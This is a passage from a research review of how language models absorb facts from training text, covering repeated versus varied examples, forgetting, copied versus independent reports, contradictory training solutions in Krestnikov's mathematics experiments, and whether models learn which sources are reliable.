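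A second version of the training text implied the facts without stating them. For example, a passage might give each of three cities a colour, with Copperton green, and then say that the capital of Andoria is green. The model trained on these passages also answered every simple question correctly, and it got 92.5% of the combined questions right. The passages convey the same claims and give no extra reason to believe them, but the model can't lower its loss just by associating "Andoria" with "Copperton", because the other two cities also appear alongside "Andoria". Documents that support one another might have a similar effect if predicting one required inferring something from another, but this experiment didn't test that, because each inference stayed within a single passage.

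O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap between reciting a fact and using it. One of their invented facts is that the metal Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. A test question asks whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict accuracy counts only answers that reach the correct conclusion, in this case that the container would melt. Lenient accuracy also counts answers that state the relevant fact, such as "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C", without answering the question. The gap is lenient accuracy minus strict accuracy, so a large gap means the model can often state a fact without being able to apply it.

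After training on repeated statements, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, models with about 4 and 8 billion weights, were 26 to 28 percentage points less accurate on questions that required applying a fact than on questions that asked for the fact itself. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Extending the repeated training from 24 steps to 192 did not close the gap, since the models stayed accurate when asked for the fact but did not consistently improve at applying it. Extra support for the facts does not seem to explain the smaller gap after varied training either, since most of the benefit remained without worked consequences.

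Two studies with longer documents are harder to interpret. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that models learned facts about invented events better from documents in a range of styles than from concise lists of the same facts. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false claims in models using a fixed total of 40,000 documents. Making those documents more diverse had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved generalisation. Varied documents differ in style, but they can also add details that make a claim more plausible, and neither study separates these two effects.

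### Whether varied examples protect a fact from forgetting

O'Neill and colleagues' sequence of twenty facts seems to show that varied examples make a fact last, but the later facts in those runs also had varied examples. In a further experiment, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, choosing the type of training separately for each stage. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact after the model was taught the other ten.

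| Training for the ten later facts | First fact repeated | First fact varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Varied examples | 47.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples of the first fact did not clearly improve its retention (estimated effect −2.4 points, 95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1). Switching the later facts to varied examples raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points. Retention was therefore better in the twenty-fact sequence mainly because later training did less damage, rather than because the model had learned the earlier facts more firmly.

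Part of that damage may come from how much the weights changed. Training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. The experiment did not control for the size of the changes.

A model that failed to answer questions about a fact had not necessarily lost all trace of it. O'Neill and colleagues looked at repeated-statement facts on which the model failed every question after the full sequence. The log probability of the original statement had typically kept 69% of the increase it gained in training. More than two thirds of the wrong answers included material from facts taught later. A study of corroboration would need to report both question accuracy and the log probability of the original statement, since a fact could seem firmly held by one measure and absent by the other.

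### Copies and separate reports

Much of the work on fact learning excludes corroboration by design. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), for example, uses biographies in which no fact follows from any other, to separate recall from reasoning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's rate of belief in false facts rose from 0.08 with one training document per fact to 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Because the number of mentions also rose, this result does not isolate the effect of corroboration.

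Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, come closer by comparing different kinds of report while keeping the number of reports fixed. They gave four models news reports in the prompt and asked whether the claim in them was true. The table shows the share of 80 false claims about invented people that each model accepted. Apart from the reports, the models had almost no basis for judging these claims, and they accepted at most 1% without a report.

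| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% |

Copies from three outlets strongly swayed the two smallest models, although copying adds no evidence. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted differently worded reports significantly more often than copies, and Llama 3.2 accepted the copies more often. Different wording doesn't prove independence, since one newspaper can rewrite another's story. Adding a note that the three wordings were rewrites of a single story lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 100% to 36%.

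Even that response did not track the number of independent sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims when it saw a single report with no note, but none when it saw three identical copies with a note that they came from one source. When given three copies and the note, it also rejected every true claim about invented people. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models discount exact repetitions in a prompt. These tests measure how models weigh reports they can see side by side, not what they learn from reports scattered through training.

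Metales and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a simulated stream of claims, in which each false claim had one original report and ten copies. The model absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every report, and 83% when it trained only on the first report of each claim, a difference small enough to be chance. The difference may have been small because the training procedure also replayed claims it had already accepted, so a claim that entered once could come up many times. The training text for each claim was a short sentence, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", and the experiment did not compare the ten copies with eleven independent reports.

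None of these training experiments holds the number of mentions fixed while varying how independent they are. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) offers a possible design, although it studies documents in the prompt. It compares up to five copies of one document, the same number of rewordings of it, and the same number of separate documents from different genres. For Velling, the training text could contain five copies of the encyclopedia entry, five paraphrases of it, or five records that give 1961 based on separate evidence, with the paraphrases as varied in style as the records.

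## When training documents contradict one another, which answer does the model favour?

Models trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions can assign slightly higher probability to the correct ones, but usually only if the errors are random. Most of the evidence comes from Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics problems.

### Equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions

Each of Krestnikov's main training texts contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step working. Every problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, one problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and gets 2x + 15. A random error might change the last step to 2x + 11, and the next problem would contain an unrelated error. A coherent error comes from applying a false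 rule to every problem of a type, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that 3 × (2x + 5) always becomes 6x + 5.

The main models share the basic design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and have between 3.5 and 86 million weights. They start from random weights, so they have no earlier mathematical training. Krestnikov trained four copies of each model in each condition and scored them on problems from the training text, where the frequency of each answer is known exactly.

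### Why pairwise comparisons mislead

Comparing the correct answer with a single false one exaggerates a model's preference, as it did with Marta Velling's ten wrong birth years. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of four false answers 0.125, the comparison gives the correct answer

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 80%

although the correct share is only 50%.

Pair accuracy, the usual measure in this field, exaggerates even more. It is the percentage of comparisons in which the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability than a single false answer, so this model would score 100%.

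In Krestnikov's main text, each problem has only one wrong answer, so a model that memorised everything would split its probability evenly between two solutions. The models did not remember exactly which error went with which problem, and they spread probability over many plausible errors. Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced, an average of 12 per problem, and added up their probabilities. A model that matches the frequencies in the text scores 50% on this measure, whether or not it remembers the particular error.

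### Random errors lose a little probability, coherent errors none

The table shows the results for the main text. The last column covers only problems whose correct and false solutions are equally long.

| Weights | Correct share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors | Correct share, coherent errors of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
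| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million weights, the correct share against random errors was 9 points above frequency matching, and it was above 50% in all four copies of the model. Pair accuracy was 37 points above 50%, a margin about four times as large. Krestnikov used a different generator to build a second text, in which each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution but not both. The correct share on that text was 59.4% at the same model size.

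The smaller models had correct shares below 50% on the main text, but they did not necessarily favour the errors. A small model gives some probability to answers it has never seen, and this stray probability becomes large when summed over a dozen false answers. To estimate its size, Krestnikov trained models on a related text with no wrong answers, where the correct share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million weights but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The measure could therefore miss a small model's weak preference for correct answers. On the second text the preference was already visible at 12 million weights, with a correct share of 57.6%, so the model size at which it appears depends on the text.

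Against coherent errors, the correct share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. It fell below 50% mostly because the false solutions were shorter than the correct ones, by 0.58 tokens on average. The probability of a whole solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer solutions tend to have lower probabilities. On problems with solutions of equal length, the correct share was 46.7% to 49.3%. An earlier draft attributed the shortfall to the simplicity of the false rules, but Krestnikov now says this was wrong.

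The kind of error also affected the solutions the models wrote when choosing the most probable token at each step. Among models with 86 million weights, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of 500 test problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. Part of this gap may arise because random errors spread probability over several wrong answers. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, the model will write the correct one even though the wrong answers have a combined probability of 0.6.

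### When wrong answers are in the majority

A coherent false system needs only a small majority to win most comparisons. Krestnikov varied the proportion of correct and false solutions for models with 3.5 million weights:

| Correct / false solutions in the text | Pairs in which the false solution is more probable |
|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 52.8% |
| 40 / 60 | 72.2% |
| 30 / 70 | 85.3% |
| 20 / 80 | 90.4% |

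Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false answer. But 72.2% is the share of pairs in which the false solution was more probable, not the share of the probability it received. A model that matched frequencies exactly would give the false solution a probability of 0.6 at 40/60, making it the more probable answer in every pair. The results therefore fit imperfect frequency matching and don't suggest that the models favoured the majority answer more than its frequency warranted.

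Krestnikov trained models with 86 million weights on one, two or four different random wrong solutions for each correct one. If the models had matched the frequencies in the training data, correct solutions would have received 50%, 33.3% and 20% of the probability. They received 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. On problems with solutions of equal length, the excess over frequency matching was 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 percentage points. Krestnikov concludes that the preference for correct solutions does not shrink as the number of different random errors rises, but does not claim that it grows. With four errors for each correct solution, the wrong solutions together still received about 64% of the probability.

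### Two failed tests of compression

If the preference comes from compression, false answers that take more bits to describe should lose more probability. Krestnikov designed two experiments to test this prediction, and neither supported it.

One of them used several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random each time. Each rule was short, but a model could not predict which one a given problem would use. Choosing among N equally likely rules costs an extra log₂ N bits per false solution, so the correct share should have risen with the number of rules. In models with 3.5 million weights, it did not:

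| False rules per problem type | Pair accuracy | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Adding a second rule raised pair accuracy by 32 points but left the correct share almost unchanged, because the two rules split the half of the probability that went to false answers. The correct share fell later partly because the measure counts more stray probability as the list of false answers grows.

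The first version of the paper used this jump in pair accuracy as its main evidence for compression. An old abstract by Krestnikov, still online, reports that a second false rule restores most of the preference for truth, and that accuracy against random errors rises from 65% to 85% as model size increases. Both results are based on pair accuracy. The current version withdraws the claims that the preference depends on description length and that it appears at every model size.

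The other experiment used a single false rule but varied how many numbers a model had to store to apply it. The rule replaced the product a × b with

a × b + T[remainder when a is divided by L]

where T is a fixed list of L numbers. With L = 1 the rule always adds the same number, and with L = 64 it has 64 numbers to choose from. At 86 million weights, comparing the correct answer only with the false answer in the text gave 55.6% for L = 1, rising to 71.8% for L = 64. When Krestnikov counted every false answer that the list could produce, the rise disappeared, and the correct shares for lists of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. Models that had not learned the longer lists were spreading probability over the entries.

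The result for L = 1 is the exception to the finding about coherent errors. Adding the same number every time is a single rule that gives one false answer per problem, and the false solutions are as long as the correct ones. Neither a split among false answers nor a difference in length can therefore explain a correct share above 50%. The preference for correct answers was stronger in the two smallest models, at 62.6% with 3.5 million weights and 63.0% with 12 million. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication in a solution, whereas the main false rules apply throughout a type of problem. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

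### Do the false rules have to agree with one another?

A coherent error in these experiments is one that a model can predict from the problem. This is narrower than mutual consistency, because two false rules can each be regular and still contradict each other. Krestnikov tested such a pair, in which addition came out one too high and subtraction two too low. The models preferred the correct solution in 49.0% of pairs, no more than chance. But these models had 3.5 million weights, and models of that size preferred the correct solution in only 50.2% of pairs on the second text even when the errors were random. The test therefore can't show whether larger models would penalise false rules that contradict each other.

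In another variant, the coherent-error problems also included checks that linked them to other areas of mathematics. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in models with 3.5 million weights and from 51.4% to 60.5% in models with 86 million. If the false rule failed those checks, this could be the consistency effect we are looking for. But Krestnikov did not measure the correct share in this variant, so splitting might again explain the rise.

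### Errors that a model can learn to predict

A further experiment avoids the splitting problem by scoring most conditions against the same kind of list, with about 17.5 possible false answers per problem. The training text uses one false answer for each problem it gets wrong, and the conditions differ in how that answer is chosen. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determines which of ten offsets is added to the product. In harder versions, the sum of the last digits of two or three numbers determines the offset. In two other versions, the false answer is chosen at random or by a calculation that the models never learned.

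Krestnikov used a more recent design, Qwen3, in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, and tested them on problems that were not in the training text. The table shows the lowest and highest share correct across model sizes, counting only solutions of equal length.

| How the text picks the false answer | Correct share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation the models never learned | 53.2–56.1% |
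| By the last digits of three numbers (two smallest sizes) | 47.6–48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers (two smallest sizes) | 48.6–49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |
| One coherent rule, with a single possible false answer | 49.3–50.7% |
| No false answers in the text | 96.4–99.0% |

The share of correct answers was several percentage points above 50% when the models could not predict the false answer, and several points below 50% when they could. This suggests that how predictable the false answer is matters more than the length of the false rule.

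It is not clear why the share fell below 50%. The models might have moved probability towards the false system or been less sure of the correct answer. Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities and deleted the trained models, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. The texts with random and predictable errors also contained different problems, so one set could have been harder to learn.

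The false answer picked by the digit rule did not get more probability than the correct one. At 474 million weights, the correct answer had 65.1% of the probability shared between the two. If we treat the averages as one typical problem, the correct answer had about 43% of the counted probability, the false answer picked by the rule about 24%, and all the other false answers about a third. The models had learned the digit rule only partly, since a model that had learned both systems fully and matched frequencies would give 50% to the correct answer and 50% to the rule's false answer.

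### Swapping names in Wikipedia

To test whether the contrast holds outside mathematics, Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and trained models on an even mix of original and altered text. Random substitution replaced each name, date or number with an arbitrary one of the same type. Coherent substitution used the same replacement for each item throughout, for instance changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Coherent substitution is an imperfect model of falsehood because it can turn one true sentence into another, as when "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan".

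With coherent substitution, the models found the original more probable in 45.9% to 48.7% of 2,000 pairs of new paragraphs, so they showed no preference for it. With random substitution, the figure was 69.5% to 71.5%. The first version's abstract gave this contrast as 71% against 46%, but the higher figure can't be interpreted. Random substitution of the eight items in a typical paragraph allows so many false versions that a model that only matched frequencies would find the original more probable in nearly every pair. The altered paragraphs were also about 28 characters longer than the originals, and only 1% of pairs were equally long.

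Krestnikov then tried paragraphs with a single replaceable item, whose false versions could all be counted, about 2,800 for each paragraph. But at 86 million weights, a model trained only on unaltered Wikipedia gave the original 5.6% of the counted probability, when it should have been close to 100%. For coherent substitution in these paragraphs, the share was 52.4% with a standard deviation of 4 points, based on only 25 problems of equal length per model. The Wikipedia tests are therefore evidence that models don't disfavour coherent errors, but they provide no evidence about random ones.

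### Comparable results from other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated Krestnikov's experiments. The closest parallel is *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which simulated many authors writing about invented facts. Each author knew a set fraction of the facts and had a separately drawn false belief about each remaining fact. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on ten million paragraphs. With 100 authors, each right about 20% of the facts, the model's most probable answer was correct more than 80% of the time.

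We would expect this from frequency matching. If 20 authors in 100 give the correct answer and the other 80 are spread over dozens of wrong ones, the correct answer is the most common. When the model instead sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model sticks to its most probable answers. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that gives a correct answer 0.5 and four false answers 0.125 each will write the correct one half the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it does so

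0.5² / (0.5² + 4 × 0.125²) = 80%

of the time, and this approaches 100% as the temperature falls to zero. *Transcendence* (2024) proves a general version for a source that sometimes answers at random and otherwise answers correctly. A model trained on that source will outperform it at any low enough temperature. Lowering the temperature does not help if most authors share the same mistake, because the mistake is then the most probable answer.

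*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found a similar contrast with models from the GPT-4 family. The researchers trained simple classifiers on one model's activations, using labels that were partly wrong. The classifiers became substantially more accurate than their training labels when the researchers had flipped labels at random. But when the wrong labels came from a weaker classifier that used some of the same features, the new classifiers reproduced many of its mistakes and improved little.

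In a fine-tuning version, the researchers wrote the weaker model's label into every prompt, which made its errors trivial to copy. The stronger model then closed only 0.2% of the accuracy gap between the weaker model and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% normally. There were only two possible labels, so wrong answers could not be spread across several alternatives. But accuracy depends only on which label the model gives the higher probability, and when most labels are right, a model that simply matches their frequencies will favour the correct one.

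Errors within a single document show a related pattern. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on addition problems with the working written out. The model learned addition perfectly even when 70% of the digits in the working were random, and failed only at 90%. Errors did much more damage, even at lower rates, when later steps carried them forward. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that when a wrong digit is isolated, the model can use the surrounding steps, which conflict with it, to predict the right continuation. A carried error agrees with everything that follows it. All the steps were in the model's context at once, so the experiment does not show that models can compare separate documents.

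The contrast also appears in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training reinforces those that a checker accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares checkers that make different kinds of mistake. After training with a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers at random, two models solved 84.0% and 89.7% of problems on the first attempt. After training with one that accepted any numerical answer close enough to the correct one, they solved 66.9% and 50.8%. The checkers may have differed in how many wrong answers they accepted as well as in which ones.

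### How far the results extend to large models

Krestnikov's largest model has less than 1% as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The preference for correct answers over random errors changed little between 418 million and 3.08 billion weights. But the larger models did not get proportionately more training, so this does not show what would happen if they were fully trained. The network's design may also matter, since a GPT-2-style model with 413 million weights had a correct share of only 51.2% on the same test, too close to 50% to count as a preference.

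The difference in subject matter may be more important than the difference in size. A model that has learned algebra can work out the correct solution to a problem it has never seen, so thousands of other solutions help it predict each one. Marta Velling's birth year can't be worked out from a general rule. If half the pages about her give 1961 and the rest are spread over ten other years, only documents such as the newspaper story could make 1961 more predictable than its frequency suggests. Krestnikov's mathematics texts don't test whether a model would connect such documents to her birth year.

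Experiments on contradictory biographies come closer to this case. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four pretrained models, with about 1 to 4 billion weights each, on biographies of invented people. A thousand of these people had two biographies that were identical except for the university or employer. They also trained comparison models on the same people with only one biography each, and read each model's prediction layer by layer.

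In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the entropy of both versions' predictions fell until layer 40. After that, it continued towards 0 in the comparison version but rose towards 1 in the conflicted version. If the units are bits, 1 is the entropy of an even split between two answers, so the result is roughly what frequency matching would produce. Results for the other three models were similar. Nothing else in the text supported either biography, so the experiment could not have detected an effect of corroboration.

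Pham and colleagues also found that conflicts about invented people behave differently from conflicts about real subjects. They copied activations from the comparison model into the conflicted one and checked whether its answer switched. In OPT-2.7B, a model with 2.7 billion weights, copying activations at the most effective layer switched 66.5% of answers about invented people but only 30.3% about real subjects.

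A finished chatbot's answers are also an imperfect test of what it learned in pretraining, because developers train it further afterwards. Kalai and colleagues note that this later training reduces some of the errors a model picks up from its text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A chatbot that rejects a popular falsehood may have learned to do so at that stage, even if pretraining had made it more likely to state the falsehood than the truth.

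## Do models learn which sources agree with the rest of their training text?

In fine-tuning experiments, language models learn which sources usually agree with other documents, and new claims from those sources then affect the models' answers more than claims from other sources do. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens in ordinary pretraining.

Suppose a newspaper has printed thousands of birth years that match registries and encyclopedias, while a gossip site's birth years usually conflict with them. The two then give different birth years for someone mentioned nowhere else. The newspaper's year is more likely to be right, given how often its other birth years matched. A model could favour that year if it had learned that text with the newspaper's name on it tends to agree with other text. It could also rely on other cues, such as writing style or careful spelling. Agreement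 among documents would then influence what a model learns even about facts that no other document corroborates.

### Conflicting biographies in different styles

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, seem to have run the first direct test. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They gave each person two profiles that differed in all five details. Five texts in one style presented the first profile, and five in another style presented the second. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on both sets of texts and compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of each profile.

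| Styles compared | Comparisons in which the first style's version was more probable |
|---|---|
| Newspaper / novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report / novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper / social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling / poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper / scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media / novel | 50.2% |

Each version is compared with only one alternative, so these results can't come from probability splitting among several false answers, as it did in some of Krestnikov's experiments. But the 63.9% average is the percentage of comparisons won, not a share of probability, so many of the wins could be narrow. The percentage also varies widely, from 80.1% for birth dates to 55.0% for employers.

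The newspaper version did just as well (64.8%) when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not simply matching the style of the question. Two Chinese models also favoured newspapers over social media, and the preference grew with model size in the Pythia family.

These results don't show that the model was tracking agreement, because facts may be harder to learn from the novel-style texts, one of which begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803". When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, with no conflicts, it learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles, which would fit either explanation.

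### Giving one source the support of the majority

Li and colleagues propose a "consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis". It holds that a model picks up how well texts with a given feature agree with other text, and uses this to decide which texts to learn from. To test it, they needed marks that the model had never seen. They began some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper, drawn from either set A or set B, and divided the people into two groups:

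- Each person in the evidence group had one biography from an A newspaper and a conflicting one from a B newspaper. A further *m* biographies with no source supported A's version, and *n* supported B's.
- Each person in the test group had only the two conflicting biographies, one from each set.

Both versions of a test person therefore appeared equally often. If the model favoured A's version, it must have learned to do so from the evidence group.

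With five supporting biographies on each side, the model chose A's version for test people about half the time. It chose A's version more often as *m* grew relative to *n*. At nine to one, the preference built up gradually and levelled off around the tenth pass through the data.

In a harder version, every marked biography cited "Global News" with a volume number, which was below 1,000 for A and above 1,000 for B. The preference still appeared, although no fixed word distinguished the two sources.

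The same method changed the preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared when the evidence group supported the newspaper and novel versions equally, and it reversed when the group favored the novel versions nine to one. Agreement can therefore override a style preference during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether agreement had created that preference in pretraining.

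The model's activations separated A newspapers from B newspapers when the source name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end. We would expect this from next-token prediction, because a name at the end comes too late to help predict the facts in the biography.

The supporting biographies only reworded one version, so they added no independent evidence for it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn which source agrees with the version repeated most often. If most of the biographies had copied an error, the model would have favored the source that shared it.

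The test statements also named no source. The model may have learned B's claims about the test people equally well but tied them to B's name. Asking the model what a B newspaper had reported would have distinguished this possibility from weaker learning.

### Random tags that signal reliability

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) separates a model's learning about a source from its learning of that source's later claims. In implicit meta-learning, ordinary training changes how much a model learns from different kinds of text, without being designed to.

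The researchers gave famous people random strings as aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag. There were two tags, also random strings. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the aliases, for example that xyz was a queen. In the first stage of fine-tuning, the answers about an alias always fitted the person named in its definition if the definition had the reliable tag, and never did if it had the unreliable one.

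In the second stage, the model (Pythia, with 2.8 billion weights) trained only on definitions of new aliases. A third of the definitions had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable tag, and a third had a new tag as a control. No questions about these aliases appeared in training, so the tags were the only clue to which definitions to use. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who repeated the experiment 20 times with different random strings, describe the differences as small but significant. The gap was larger when they asked directly whom an alias stood for.

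The training loss was almost the same whichever tag a definition carried, so the model had learned to reproduce all the definitions about equally well. The definitions differed in whether the model could use them to answer questions.

The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were in the first stage. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference, but the model still absorbed definitions more when they fitted the question-and-answer documents than when they clashed with them. This is close to a direct effect of corroboration, because an answer such as "queen" supports the claim that xyz is Cleopatra without repeating it. The experiment had no neutral comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from support and how much from contradiction.

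When the tags were 95% reliable, they affected what the model learned more than the evidence about an individual claim did. The model learned contradicted definitions with the reliable tag better than supported definitions with the unreliable tag. A source with a good record could therefore lead a model to learn a false claim even when other training text contradicts it.

One objection is that the unreliable source was always wrong, which is unrealistic. The model might have learned that the unreliable tag means "is not", and being told that an alias "is not Curie" would rightly teach it little about whom the alias stands for. Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss this reading but doubt it could have predicted their results. The gap also shrank as the tags became less reliable, which suggests the effect does not depend on a perfect signal.

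The result for the control tag is harder to explain. On direct questions, the model recalled definitions with this new tag better than those with the reliable one. If it had learned to give extra weight to the reliable tag, we would expect the opposite. It may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable tag, but that would not explain the difference between the new and reliable tags. When the researchers combined both stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

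The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights, and it usually required the person's name to come last in the definition. It also appeared weakly in a small model trained from scratch on an artificial number task. When that task included more training questions about each alias, the model answered new questions almost perfectly and the definitions stopped making a difference. We would expect this from the loss, since knowing which sources are reliable lowers it very little when there is plenty of direct evidence.

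### How a tag could change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest an explanation based on gradients. The gradient of a document's loss is a list of numbers that shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a small step, of size η, in the opposite direction. After a step on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by approximately

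change in question loss ≈ −η (gradient of definition · gradient of question)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn to recite the definition with almost no effect on the answer.

The researchers measured this alignment for the new aliases before training the model on any of their definitions. The gradients for definitions were more aligned with the gradients for their corresponding questions when the definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. The first stage had therefore changed the weights so that an update on a definition with the reliable tag did more to improve related answers.

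It is unclear what produces the alignment. Training on small batches may favour weights for which different batches have similar gradients. Consistent with this, the effect weakened as batches grew and effectively disappeared when every step used the whole dataset. But the model's general performance also fell, so these results do not isolate the cause.

Alternatively, the model might retrieve a definition's tag when it answers a question and ignore the definition if the tag is the unreliable one. A probe trained on the model's activations during questions could not predict which tag an alias had carried, which makes this explanation less likely. But the model might store the information in a form that a simple probe can't read.

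### Sources named in a prompt

Many studies instead give a model conflicting claims in a prompt and name the source of each. This tests how the model uses what it already knows about a source, not how much it learns from that source during training.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one detail about an invented person, building or other subject. The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they named a source for each table. They also invented the sources, so no model could have learned a source's track record in training. Overall, government agencies ranked first, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users last.

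Repeating the less credible claim reversed the preference. The table shows what happened when social media users contradicted a government agency.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in probability | Version favoured |
|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points | Government |

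A second user had little additional effect unless the table appeared again. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Similarly, copies from several outlets swayed some of the models that Metales and colleagues tested. Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

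A model can also rank sources correctly but fail to act on the ranking. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models an encyclopedia article and a piece of fan fiction that contradicted it, and told them to ignore untrustworthy sources. GPT-4o failed to give the encyclopedia's answer 24.3% of the time. OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem before answering, failed 2.8% of the time. But when fan fiction was the only relevant source and the right response was to decline to answer, o3 repeated the fan fiction's claim 99.8% of the time.

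Preferences of this kind don't show that a model has tracked which sources agree with other text. The model could have learned that government registries are reliable from documents that say so. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested a simple version of this idea by counting how often source names appear in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' rankings of the sources, but they came from other large text collections because the models' own training data was not public.

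### Whether the effect carries over to pretraining

The fine-tuning experiments made the signal unusually clear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attached each of two tags to a large share of the definitions and trained on the first-stage data for 20 epochs. Pretraining text, by contrast, comes from a vast number of sources, many of which appear only a few times. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that it usually comes without source information, so models have mostly style to tell sources apart. Models also rarely see two documents on the same subject together, which makes contradictions harder to detect.

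The batch-size result doesn't clearly predict what happens in pretraining either, because pretraining batches are large in absolute terms but a tiny share of all the text. It is more encouraging that the effect grows with model size and appears in a model trained from scratch.

Another experiment with models trained from scratch shows that marking useful text can help a model learn from it without any agreement among claims. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which one eighth of the text was biographies that each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk biographies, drawn from a pool of people so large that most never appeared. The junk cut the amount the models learned from the useful biographies by as much as a factor of 20. When each useful biography began with a special token, the reduction was only a factor of two. The token marked text that would be repeated, and none of the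 other text contradicted that text. A model might therefore learn more from Wikipedia because websites copy it so often, whether or not its claims agree with independent reports.

Several groups have since added source labels to realistic pretraining text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of one trained normally on 240 billion.

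Replacing each domain with a random string worked just as well. The strings had no reputation, but documents from the same site still shared a string, so a model could have learned from it how reliable the site was, as Pythia did with the random tags. However, labels that gave only a document's topic worked almost as well, and a topic reveals much less about reliability. Gao and colleagues suggest that models may learn to favour useful sources, or that labels may just help them organise the text, but they did not test either explanation.

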